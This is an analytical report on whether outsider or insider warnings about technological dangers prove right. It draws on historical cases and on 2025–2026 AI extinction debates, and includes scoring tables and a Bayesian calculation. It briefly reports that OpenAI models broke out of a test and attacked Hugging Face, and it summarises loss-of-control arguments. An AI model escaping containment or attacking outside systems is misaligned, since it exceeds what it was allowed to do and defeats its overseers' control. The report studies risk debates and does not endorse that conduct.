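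After that, nobody could describe the warning as the concern of only a self-taught writer and a few philosophers. But LeCun did not sign. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of doom of 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and less than 0.01 percent for LeCun. People in the list don't all mean the same thing by doom, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The three men have similar training, worked in the same field and won the same prize, yet LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times lower than the other two.

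Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) summarizes their argument that nothing stops machine intelligence at the human level. They argue that engineers can't inspect a neural network's plans because they grow it by training instead of designing it, and that the goals engineers try to instil will stop being the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself.

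Reviewers were divided. The *Guardian* treated the argument with respect, *New Scientist* rejected it, and the science writer Adam Becker complained in the *Atlantic* that the book lacked scientific evidence for its main claim. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the case for near-certain extinction was weak. His objection is the most telling because he too accepts that the danger is real. Showing that a catastrophe is almost certain takes a much stronger argument than showing that it might happen.

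### The warnings of 2026

For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

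The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause, as Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. They worried that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and wanted governments to be able to slow progress if it then became too fast to control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign, though he said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down.

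In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote in a post, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Financial Express reports that this was Hubinger's own view, not the company's, and that he considered the risk from present models low.

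Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that Coxon was right, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date, and Williams reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

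In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models.

These statements show that serious worry exists inside the companies, but not how common it is, because people who speak up after a colleague resigns are not a random sample of the staff. The large survey doesn't show this either. Its organisers think it under-represents the leading companies, which publish less and less at the venues used to find people to survey.

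### The sceptics

LeCun, Gary Marcus and Emily Bender doubt different things, though they are often listed together as sceptics. LeCun doubts that AI will escape control. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract the premises of arguments from interviews on a podcast, and compares LeCun's with Yampolskiy's. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. He also argues that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that countermeasures have always followed new technology. Yampolskiy replies that people would get no second chance after a mistake with a superintelligent system.

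The two men agree on what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men disagree about how fast the technology will advance and whether people can recover from its failures. This is evidence against attributing LeCun's confidence to ignorance, since he answers the arguments he rejects.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University, doubts that today's methods will lead to general intelligence. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but the systems have improved greatly since then. His broader point still has support, since just over half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet he does not think AI is safe. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and two months later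 he asked the Senate for a regulator.

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, including biased output and fluent text produced without understanding. She regards talk of extinction as a distraction from these harms. A tally could therefore count her as either someone who warns about AI or a critic of such warnings, unless it specifies the claim.

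Another sceptic, Heidy Khlaaf, objects to the form of the prediction. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate is hard to refute, because humanity would probably survive the decade even if he were right about the odds. The same was true of Bertrand Russell's odds on nuclear war. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus that kills everyone, because many steps have to go right in the proper order. Few of the warners have his training in biology, which bears on this part of the argument, so biology is arguably a third relevant field.

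The table scores the three best-known sceptics as of 2023, when each took part in the public dispute over extinction. At that time, the establishment supported continued development with voluntary safety tests.

| Dimension | LeCun | Marcus | Bender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Inside: doctorate | Inside: doctorate | Inside: doctorate |
| Field: machine learning | Inside | Inside, narrowly: research on neural networks and the mind | Inside: research on language technology |
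| Field: AI safety | Outside | Outside | Doubtful: studied present harms, not loss of control |
| Employment | Inside: chief AI scientist at Meta | Outside: had left his university post | Outside: university post only |
| Funding | Inside: Meta | Probably outside: no laboratory or grant | Inside: university and public grants |
| Stance | Doubtful: attacked licensing proposals | Outside: signed the pause letter | Outside: demanded rules against present harms |
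| Independent of developers | No | Yes | Yes |

### Company interests and donors' money

Regulatory capture is what happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. A large company can afford a licence, while a small rival, or a group that gives its models away, may not be able to. That October LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind of attempting exactly this. (LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was giving its models away.)

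The usual answer to the charge that AI risk warnings are marketing is that the main warning is older than the companies, and that many of the people who repeat it have nothing to sell. Wiener made the core argument in 1960. Hinton left Google before he spoke, and Coxon gave up his job and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." OpenAI also opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, which would be odd if it wanted to be regulated. Critics may reply that it wanted only rules it had chosen.

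The charge is stronger against company heads than against employees. If governments slowed everyone at the frontier, the leading companies might keep their lead. The signatories of the July petition argue, also plausibly, that no company can slow down alone because its competitors would overtake it. Altman himself said that a slowdown must not "feel like regulatory capture" or like collusion between the companies, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. In saying so, he at least concedes that people have grounds for suspicion.

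Critics of independent safety researchers also say that a few rich donors created their field. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It paid for Russell's safety centre at Berkeley, supported AI Impacts and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Defenders answer that governments funded almost no such work, so anyone who wanted to do it had to find a donor. They can also point to the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate was still 10 percent, though most of them presumably received no money from the foundation.

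That is a good answer to the claim that donors invented the worry, but their money may still have affected the research. Researchers who thought the danger negligible had little reason to apply for grants to study it, so donors could end up with a field full of worried people without dictating anyone's conclusions.

Philanthropic money also makes the funding dimension awkward to apply. A safety researcher who lives on donations is an insider if the relevant specialty is AI safety, where philanthropy is one of the normal sources of funding, but an outsider if it is machine learning, where most funding comes from companies and government agencies.

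### When the developers are also the establishment

In the ozone dispute, the developers were separate from the establishment. DuPont made CFCs, and officials relied on others to judge them. The leading AI companies build the most powerful models and also supply much of the expertise officials rely on. They employ many of the researchers who understand these models, and they decide who may examine a model before its release. METR, a nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack but needed OpenAI's cooperation to do so.

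The Atomic Energy Commission similarly combined the two roles when it employed Gofman and Tamplin. But it was a single public agency that answered to Congress, whereas the AI companies are private and compete with one another. An employee who quits one AI company can often find similar work at another, which Gofman could not do in nuclear research. Competition also gives each company a reason to keep developing AI even when its own staff are frightened.

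Governments have some experts of their own, but they often come from the companies. Christiano worked at OpenAI before he led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Irving became chief scientist of its British counterpart. Officials don't always do what the companies want. According to The Straits Times, the US government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds earlier in 2026, then later reversed the orders.

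An employee of a leading company therefore counts as inside both the establishment and the developers, and leaves both on resigning. Hubinger and Coxon gave nearly the same warning in the same week. Hubinger counts as an insider because he was still employed, while Coxon counts as an outsider because he had just resigned, even though he had learned what he knew at the companies. For someone in his position, the resignation date is of little use unless the record also includes the job he left.

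The table scores one person as the example of each kind of warner, at the time of the statement described above. Yudkowsky's scores for 2001 still apply to his first warning. Coxon's field is hard to score from publications because companies keep much of their work on training models private.

| Dimension | Independent writer: Yudkowsky, 2025 | Academic: Bengio, 2023 | Company head: Amodei, 2026 | Departing employee: Coxon, 2026 |
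|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Outside: no degree | Inside: doctorate | Inside: doctorate in physics | Inside: research posts at two companies |
| Field: machine learning | Outside | Inside | Inside | Probably inside: trained new models |
| Field: AI safety | Inside | Outside: turned to it in 2023 | Inside: co-wrote an early safety paper | Probably outside |
| Employment | Outside: his own institute | Inside: advised the Canadian government | Inside: runs Anthropic | Outside: had just left Anthropic |
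| Funding | Inside for AI safety, outside for machine learning | Inside: public research money | Inside: company money | Inside until he resigned |
| Stance | Outside: demands a worldwide ban | Outside: signed the pause letter | Doubtful: many in the establishment also want a slower pace | Outside: accused both companies and asked them to coordinate |
| Independent of developers | Yes | Yes, unless university research counts as development | No | Not until he resigned |

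## How the record changes with the definition

Jacob Coxon became an outsider by resigning, and changing the definition of "outsider" can likewise reclassify a whole list of past warnings. The count below combines the warnings about ozone, climate, radiation, reactors and nanotechnology with four others. It leaves out AI because nobody knows yet how those warnings will turn out.

### Four more warnings

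Rachel Carson warned in *Silent Spring* (1962) that DDT and other pesticides were killing wildlife and could give people cancer. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, describes her as a sophisticated writer with some scientific training who did not work as a research scientist. She had a master's degree in zoology, had left her government job in 1952 and supported herself by writing books. She also wanted much less spraying than officials allowed, so she was an outsider on all five dimensions. Later research confirmed that DDT thins the eggshells of birds of prey. The evidence that it causes cancer in people is weaker, so her warning about wildlife counts as borne out.

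Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring the age of the Earth when he found far more lead in his chemicals, and in soil and ice, than theory predicted. In 1965 he argued in a medical journal that doctors had mistaken the typical level of lead in the body for a natural one. Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead, and makers of leaded petrol funded his laboratory. Kehoe had found lead even in people he thought unexposed, but they were factory workers and Mexican villagers who ate from lead-glazed dishes. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, quotes Kehoe's referee report on Patterson's article, which called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field and recommended publication so that he would display his faults.

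Kehoe had a point about the field, since Patterson had studied rocks, not poisons. But Patterson had a doctorate from Chicago, according to Caltech's *Clair Cameron Patterson Oral History Interview*. He held no post in the bodies that advised on lead. His money came from the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, which makes him an insider on funding, but only narrowly, because the lead industry paid for nearly all research on the subject. Neither renewed his contract after he told visitors from the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the petrol additive, that their business was poisoning people. It is unclear whether his stance made him an outsider, because the 1965 article challenged the official view, but he did not openly attack the Public Health Service until 1966, before a Senate committee.

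His warning proved correct. The Oxford Lead Symposium credits him with showing that people in the 1960s carried 600 times as much lead as people did before industry, though Needleman puts the figure at 100 times. Needleman's own 1979 study linked lower intelligence scores in children to lead levels too low to cause obvious poisoning.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They asked researchers to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the resulting bacteria might spread resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. They wrote as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and several of them did such work themselves. They therefore count as insiders on every criterion except field, which cannot be applied because no specialty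 studied the hazard yet. Fifty years of experiments have not produced the harm they feared, though the early ones took place under strict safety rules.

In 1999 Walter Wagner, whom Discover's *Taking Particle Physics to Court* describes as a former nuclear safety officer, wrote to Scientific American to ask whether a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island might make a black hole that would swallow the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this in his published reply, but added that the collisions might produce strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter. According to Scientific American, the exchange set off a wave of newspaper stories about disaster. Physics World attributes the fear of strangelets to Wagner, but by Scientific American's account Wilczek, an insider, brought them up.

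Brookhaven's director appointed a panel of physicists. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) reports that the panel examined black holes, strangelets and an instability of the vacuum. *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?*, a paper by physicists, says that any strangelets should be too small to be dangerous.

Wagner had no research doctorate, no publications in particle physics, no laboratory post and no grant. He counts as an insider only when the definition is based on stance, because his letter described a danger and demanded nothing. In 2008 he sued to delay the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. The judge ruled against him because the US government does not control CERN, according to Discover's *Judge*, and so never had to decide whether the physics was right. That collider and the one his letter warned about have both run for years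 without the harm he described.

### The combined table

The table scores each warning as of its date. A joint warning counts as inside on a dimension if at least one of its authors was inside, so Kendall's doctorate also counts for Ford. The table omits Callendar, Revelle and Suess because they did not clearly warn of harm, and Exxon's modellers because their memos were private.

| Warning | Credentials | Field | Employment | Funding | Stance | Outcome |
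|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plass, climate, 1956 | In | In | Out | In | In | Borne out |
| Carson, pesticides, 1962 | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Borne out |
| Patterson, lead, 1965 | In | Out | Out | In | Doubtful | Borne out |
| Gofman and Tamplin, radiation, 1969 | In | In | In | In | Out | Contested |
| Kendall and Ford, reactors, 1971 | In | Out | Out | Out | Out | Contested |
| Rowland and Molina, ozone, 1974 | In | Out | Out | In | In | Borne out |
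| Berg and colleagues, recombinant DNA, 1974 | In | Undefined | In | In | In | Not borne out |
| Hansen, climate, 1981 | In | In | In | In | In | Borne out |
| Drexler, nanotechnology, 1986 | Out | Undefined | Out | Undefined | In | Contested (untested) |
| Wagner, colliders, 1999 | Out | Out | Out | Out | In | Not borne out |
| Joy, nanotechnology, 2000 | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Contested (untested) |

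Later evidence partly supports each of the two nuclear warnings, and nobody can test the two about nanotechnology. The next table therefore gives a range, with contested warnings counted as failures in the lower number and as successes in the higher. The count for each dimension excludes undefined and doubtful entries.

| Dimension | Outsider warnings | Borne out | Contested | Range for outsiders | Range for insiders |
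|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 of 4 | 4 to 6 of 7 |
| Field | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 to 5 of 6 | 2 to 3 of 3 |
| Employment | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 to 7 of 8 | 1 to 2 of 3 |
| Funding | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 of 4 | 4 to 5 of 6 |
| Stance | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 4 of 4 | 3 to 4 of 6 |

Outsiders did worse than insiders when defined by credentials, and somewhat better when defined by employment. Under the credentials definition, outsiders were right a quarter of the time if the contested warnings count as failures. Under the employment definition, they were right 88 percent of the time if the contested warnings count as successes.

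This count is an illustration made for this report, and eleven warnings are far too few for a reliable rate. Even if outsiders by credentials were right half the time, a sample of four would contain at most one correct warning about 31 percent of the time (5/16) by chance alone. The eleven are also not a random sample, because they were included for still being argued about.

Single judgements matter a great deal in a sample this small. Carson is the only confirmed success under the credentials, funding and stance definitions. Classifying her warning as contested because of its cancer claim would lower the bottom of all three ranges to zero. Counting a joint warning as outside whenever one of its authors was an outsider would add the reactor warning to the credentials row because of Ford, making that range 1 to 4 of 5.

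### Three recounts

Each recount below starts again from the original table and changes one thing.

| Dimension | Original | Measured against developers | Callendar replaces Plass | Critics added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 1 to 3 of 4 | Unchanged | 2 to 4 of 5 | 1 to 3 of 4 |
| Field | 3 to 5 of 6 | Unchanged | 4 to 6 of 7 | 3 to 5 of 8 |
| Employment | 4 to 7 of 8 | 5 to 7 of 8 | 4 to 7 of 8 | 4 to 7 of 10 |
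| Funding | 1 to 3 of 4 | 4 to 6 of 7 | 2 to 4 of 5 | 1 to 3 of 6 |
| Stance | 1 to 4 of 4 | Unchanged | 1 to 4 of 4 | 1 to 4 of 6 |

The first change defines "outside" as independent of the technology's developers rather than of the establishment. Hansen becomes an outsider on both employment and funding, because NASA, which employed and funded him, does not sell coal. Plass, and Rowland and Molina, become outsiders on funding, because their federal funding did not come from the makers of what they warned about. Drexler's and Patterson's scores become doubtful, because Drexler was the chief advocate of the technology he warned about and Patterson got some of his funding from oil companies, which sold leaded petrol.

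In the table, changing the definition affects the results for funding most. By the first definition, one of four outsiders was certainly right. The second definition adds three outsiders, all of whom were right, which makes it four of seven. People who say that independent money makes for good warnings could be correct about the same eleven cases as people who call a warner's funding odd. The former usually mean that the money is independent of the industry, and the latter that it did not come from the ordinary grant agencies.

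If Callendar replaces Plass in the record, outsiders gain one success under each of the definitions based on credentials, field and funding. The counts based on employment and stance don't change. This recount is generous to outsiders because it treats Callendar's account of the mechanism as a warning.

The third change counts outsiders who attacked a warning along with those who gave one. This adds Scorer on ozone and Seitz on climate, who were both wrong. Both were outsiders on field, employment, funding and stance, so the share of outsiders who were right falls on those four dimensions. It doesn't change on credentials, because both were eminent scientists. Three other critics are left out. Lindzen was an insider in 1989, Smalley's status depends on how one defines his field, and Nierenberg's 1983 report accepted that the world would warm. The lower rates reflect the choice of disputes,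 however, because Scorer and Seitz both attacked warnings that proved right.

### Which rows the AI warnings resemble

Under the credentials definition, Yudkowsky is an outsider, along with Carson, Drexler, Wagner and Joy. Bengio and Amodei both have doctorates and are among the seven insiders, most of whom were right or partly right.

If the relevant field is machine learning, Yudkowsky resembles Carson and Wagner, and Bengio resembles Plass and Hansen, who already worked on the subject. If the field is AI safety, Yudkowsky becomes the insider, and Bengio looks more like Rowland or Patterson, accomplished scientists who came from a neighbouring subject.

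If outsiders are defined by employment, Yudkowsky and Coxon join the largest group of outsiders, while Bengio and Amodei are insiders, like Hansen, Berg's committee, and Gofman and Tamplin. If an outsider is anyone who isn't developing the technology, Bengio becomes an outsider (unless university research counts as development) and Amodei remains an insider. Berg's committee is then the closest match for Amodei, because its members were also building the technology and also asked for restraint, though their warning was not borne out. Gofman and Tamplin are more like Hubinger, because all three publicly contradicted the optimism around them as employees.

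Defining outsiders by funding puts Bengio, who has public grants, in the same group as Rowland. Yudkowsky, who relies on donors, belongs with Kendall and Ford when compared with machine learning researchers, though such funding is normal in AI safety. Compared with the developers, both Bengio and Yudkowsky are outsiders. Defining outsiders by stance puts Yudkowsky, Bengio and Coxon with Carson, Joy and the two nuclear warnings, a group with one clear success and three outcomes still in dispute. No definition puts all the AI warners in the same group with the same record, so anyone who refers to "the AI warning" is choosing a warner without saying which one.

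### Warnings people remember

People who rely on remembered cases instead of a table also have a biased sample, because they remember more of the warnings that proved right, which make better stories. Suppose outsiders gave 100 warnings and 20 were right. If people remember 80 percent of the right warnings and 5 percent of the wrong ones, they remember 16 right and 4 wrong. Outsiders then appear to be right 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent.

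The error comes from the ratio between the two rates of remembering. A right warning is 16 times as likely to be remembered as a wrong one, which turns the true odds of 1 to 4 into 4 to 1. Someone who collects moral panics may instead remember wrong warnings more often. If the two rates are swapped, that person remembers 1 right warning and 64 wrong ones and concludes that outsiders are almost never right, though both people could be citing only true stories.

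People can also misremember how scientists were received. Scott Alexander's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) checks the first ten entries of a popular list of scientists whom colleagues ridiculed and who were later proved right, and finds that only about a third fit. J Harlen Bretz fits, because he endured decades of scorn for saying that a giant flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. Svante Arrhenius, who also appears in the history of climate science, was listed for his theory of charged atoms in solution, but he fits less well. His examiners doubted the theory, yet one of the leading chemists of the day travelled to Uppsala to try to recruit him.

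Alexander's verdicts rest partly on short online biographies, and the compiler of the list disputed them. Still, his check suggests that a list of vindicated outsiders can be wrong in two ways, by leaving out outsiders who failed and by including people who were hardly outsiders. He had similarly misjudged his own position, believing that he and his friends were defying a consensus about AI risk until he attended a conference where researchers from MIT and Harvard were worried too.

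If a warning of total destruction such as Wagner's came true, nobody would be left to record it. A tally can therefore list such warnings as failed or open, but can list one as fulfilled only if someone confirms the mechanism in a harmless form.

One remedy is to use a list compiled before the outcomes were known. Mazur used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book. He judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were valid more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also valid more often than those that appeared amid other alarms, but the amount of publicity made no difference.

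This is better evidence than a list from memory, but it covers only warnings that became controversies, and the category of citizen advocate mixes employment with stance. Carson is a poor fit. According to Resources, Mazur classed her as writing as a citizen, and her book followed two other chemical scares, so by both signs her warning should have been false.

### A review of alleged false alarms

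People also remember false alarms selectively, and some of the alarms were not false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the best-known examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 European Environment Agency report. For an earlier volume, the agency had asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", looked through websites, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. More than half came from a few books, mostly about overblown scares.

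Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they consulted international expert panels first, then national ones, and journal articles only if no panel had reviewed the risk.

Four cases passed. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than the department expected. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate every American against a swine flu that never spread. In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, which causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems not to matter in people. It also held back food irradiation for years after studies had found it safe for consumers.

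The other 84 fell into five groups:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk might create another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

Ozone depletion, global warming and pesticides are among the real risks. Nuclear power is among the seven cases where critics looked at only part of the risk, because its critics left out waste and cost.

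The result is a good reason to check a list of failed prophecies before accepting it, but it is weaker evidence of how often warnings are false. The 88 are a sample of complaints about regulation, so 4 divided by 88 is not the rate of false alarms among warnings in general. The definition also excludes alarms that regulators ignored. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is false and frightened many parents, but it is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine.

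The 32 undecided cases are a larger difficulty. Scientists seldom prove that something is harmless, so a false alarm may stay undecided for decades. If all 32 are false alarms, the total rises from 4 to 36. Mazur and the two reviewers also disagree about officials' 1959 warning that a weedkiller on cranberries might cause cancer. Resources reports this as a false alarm in its account of Mazur's book, while Hansen and Tickner call the evidence undecided.

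In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied to the original version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that its criteria label highly uncertain risks as real without any demonstrated harm. For example, they treat a statistical association between an exposure and a disease as if the exposure were known to cause the disease, and they treat deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the study found so few false alarms.

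Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but are confident that real false alarms are scarce. They go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, because the agency's first volume deliberately collected ignored warnings. The two sets of cases therefore cannot show which mistake is more common.

The review does not score the people who gave the warnings, but it describes some of them. The swine flu alarm came from inside the establishment. The government's vaccine advisers feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic after one soldier died at a base in New Jersey, and the experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously for mass vaccination. The programme vaccinated about 40 million people, then stopped because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness. Consumer advocate Ralph Nader's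 Health Research Group was among the few who had objected, because it thought everyone was being too alarmist. Adding that group to the third recount as a critic who was right would change the range for stance from 1–4 out of 6 to 2–5 out of 7.

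## Which kind of outsider status bears on whether a warning is true

Ralph Nader's group was right to oppose the swine flu vaccinations, but no tally of cases can show whether its outsider status contributed to that. Even a much longer tally would show only that one kind of outsider had been right more often than another. To expect that pattern to hold for the next warning, we need a reason why a person's outsider status would affect whether what they say is true. It could plausibly affect how much they know, or what they gain or lose by speaking.

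### Competence and interest

Credentials and field bear mainly on competence. Someone who has never studied how chlorine reacts with ozone can overlook a reaction that makes the danger worse just as easily as one that removes it. Employment and funding bear mainly on interest, which pushes people in a direction that others can usually predict. A reader can therefore allow for a chemist's loyalty to DuPont, but not for a mistake whose direction is unknown.

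The person who knows more about a risk may also have a financial interest in it. Robert Kehoe had studied lead in the human body for decades when Clair Patterson challenged him, but the makers of leaded petrol paid for Kehoe's laboratory. Walter Wagner had no money at stake when he asked about black holes, but he didn't know the physics. Patterson was right and Wagner wasn't, so neither expertise nor the lack of a financial interest is enough to show who is right.

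Employment also affects competence, because people learn at work. Morris Rosen knew how weak the evidence for emergency cooling was because he ran the branch of the Atomic Energy Commission that analysed it. An outsider by employment is freer to speak but may have less to report. We can infer little from funding until we know what the funder wants. The useful entry in the earlier tables here is independence from the developers.

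Stance is harder to interpret because a person may warn because he already belonged to a movement, or may start campaigning because of what he found, as Rowland did. Oreskes (2020), in *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, writes that some colleagues still thought his activism might compromise the ozone assessments. Rowland replied, "What's the use of having developed a science well enough to make predictions" if scientists then only wait for them to come true?

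Dates help separate the two kinds of stance. A campaign that began after a finding can't have biased that finding, though it may bias later work. But a finding isn't false just because the campaign came first. Kendall and Ford petitioned against the Pilgrim reactor before they had heard of the failed tests in Idaho. Their stance explains why they looked for faults, but the test results came from the commission's own laboratories and didn't depend on anyone's opinion of nuclear power.

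Oreskes suggests another sign of bias. She and Erik Conway found that a few prominent physicists had cast doubt on the science of tobacco, acid rain, ozone and global warming in turn. She argues that nobody could be a credible expert on so many subjects, so something other than expertise must have been driving the physicists. The test is useful, but it also has to apply to people who give warnings, such as Bill Joy, who warned about three technologies in one essay.

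Oreskes also distinguishes between identifying a danger and choosing a remedy. The training that lets a natural scientist detect a threat seldom covers the law or economics of dealing with it, and she thinks scientists should usually leave those questions to others. Someone who demands a ban can therefore be competent to judge the hazard but not the remedy, and showing that the ban is a bad idea does not refute the warning.

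### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change our minds. It uses three probabilities: the probability of the danger before anyone spoke (the prior), the probability that this person would warn if the danger were real, and the probability that they would warn if it were not.

probability after the warning = (prior × chance of a warning if real) ÷ (prior × chance of a warning if real + (1 − prior) × chance of a warning if not)

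Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 technologies come under suspicion and 50 of them are dangerous, a prior of 5 percent. At each developer, one knowledgeable employee would lose his job by speaking. He warns with probability 0.30 if the technology is dangerous and 0.02 if it is safe. The 50 dangerous technologies then produce 15 warnings and the 950 safe ones produce 19, so 15 of the 34 warnings, or about 44 percent, are true.

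Suppose each technology also has a campaigner who opposes it whether or not it is dangerous. He warns with probability 0.80 if the danger is real and 0.40 if it is not, which gives 40 true warnings and 380 false ones. His warning raises the probability of danger only from 5 to about 10 percent, even though he warns of far more of the real dangers than the employee does.

The results differ because the employee is 15 times as likely to warn about a real danger as about an imaginary one, while the campaigner is only twice as likely. The employee's result depends heavily on his 0.02 chance of giving a false warning, which nobody can measure. If he could easily find another job and the warning would make him briefly famous, that chance might be 0.10, and the result would fall from 44 to 14 percent.

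| Warner | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who would lose by speaking | 0.30 | 0.02 | 44% |
| Employee who risks little | 0.30 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Campaigner | 0.80 | 0.40 | 10% |
| Sincere person who knows nothing about it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5% |

A warning from someone sincere but ignorant does not change the probability that the danger is real. He may be risking a great deal, but he would give the same warning whether or not the danger existed.

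A warning isn't automatically more credible because the person giving it has something to lose. Suppose a fearless employee would warn with probability 0.60 if the danger were real and 0.04 if it were imaginary, a ratio of 15. If fear of dismissal halves both probabilities, the ratio is unchanged and the warning is equally strong evidence. The fear adds credibility only if it silences people with weak grounds more often than people with strong ones. That is plausible, but the people with the strongest grounds may also be the senior staff with the most to lose.

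The same rule applies to silence. When the campaigner says nothing, the probability drops from 5 percent to under 2, because he complains about so much. The employee's silence lowers it only to 3.6 percent, since he would probably have kept quiet anyway. So companies that point to how content their staff are offer fairly weak evidence.

The number of people who could have spoken also matters. If a company has 100 such employees who decide independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will give a false warning about a safe technology. Learning only that somebody there has warned raises the probability of danger from 5 to about 6 percent. Thirty warnings would be very strong evidence, since a safe technology would produce about two. (Real colleagues talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent and thirty warnings are weaker evidence than this calculation implies.)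 For the same reason, one researcher's resignation from an AI company should count for less than the 44 percent figure implies, unless we know roughly how many of his colleagues looked at the same evidence and stayed.

Colleagues can also discourage warnings. Oreskes reports that many scientists she and her collaborators interviewed feared that speaking out would damage their credibility with other scientists. They worried much more about overstating a threat than about understating one. If so, specialists give few false warnings but also fewer true ones than the public might want. Oreskes takes part in these disputes as well as studying their history, but her account fits the earlier finding that climate panels underestimated changes more often than they overestimated them.

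### What studies of discovery measured

Nobody seems to have measured these probabilities for warnings. But researchers have tested whether outsiders make more discoveries, and some measured different kinds of outsider separately.

Thomas Gieryn, whose work on boundaries appears earlier, tested the idea on X-ray astronomy, a specialty that began when rockets carried detectors above the atmosphere. His *The aging of a science and its exploitation of innovation* (1981) used X-ray and radio astronomy to study age and innovation, but left for later a citation analysis that would have shown whose contributions proved useful. *Marginality and Innovation in Science*, which he published with the historian Richard Hirsh in 1983, used several separate signs of marginality and found no general tendency for marginal scientists to produce more of the innovations.

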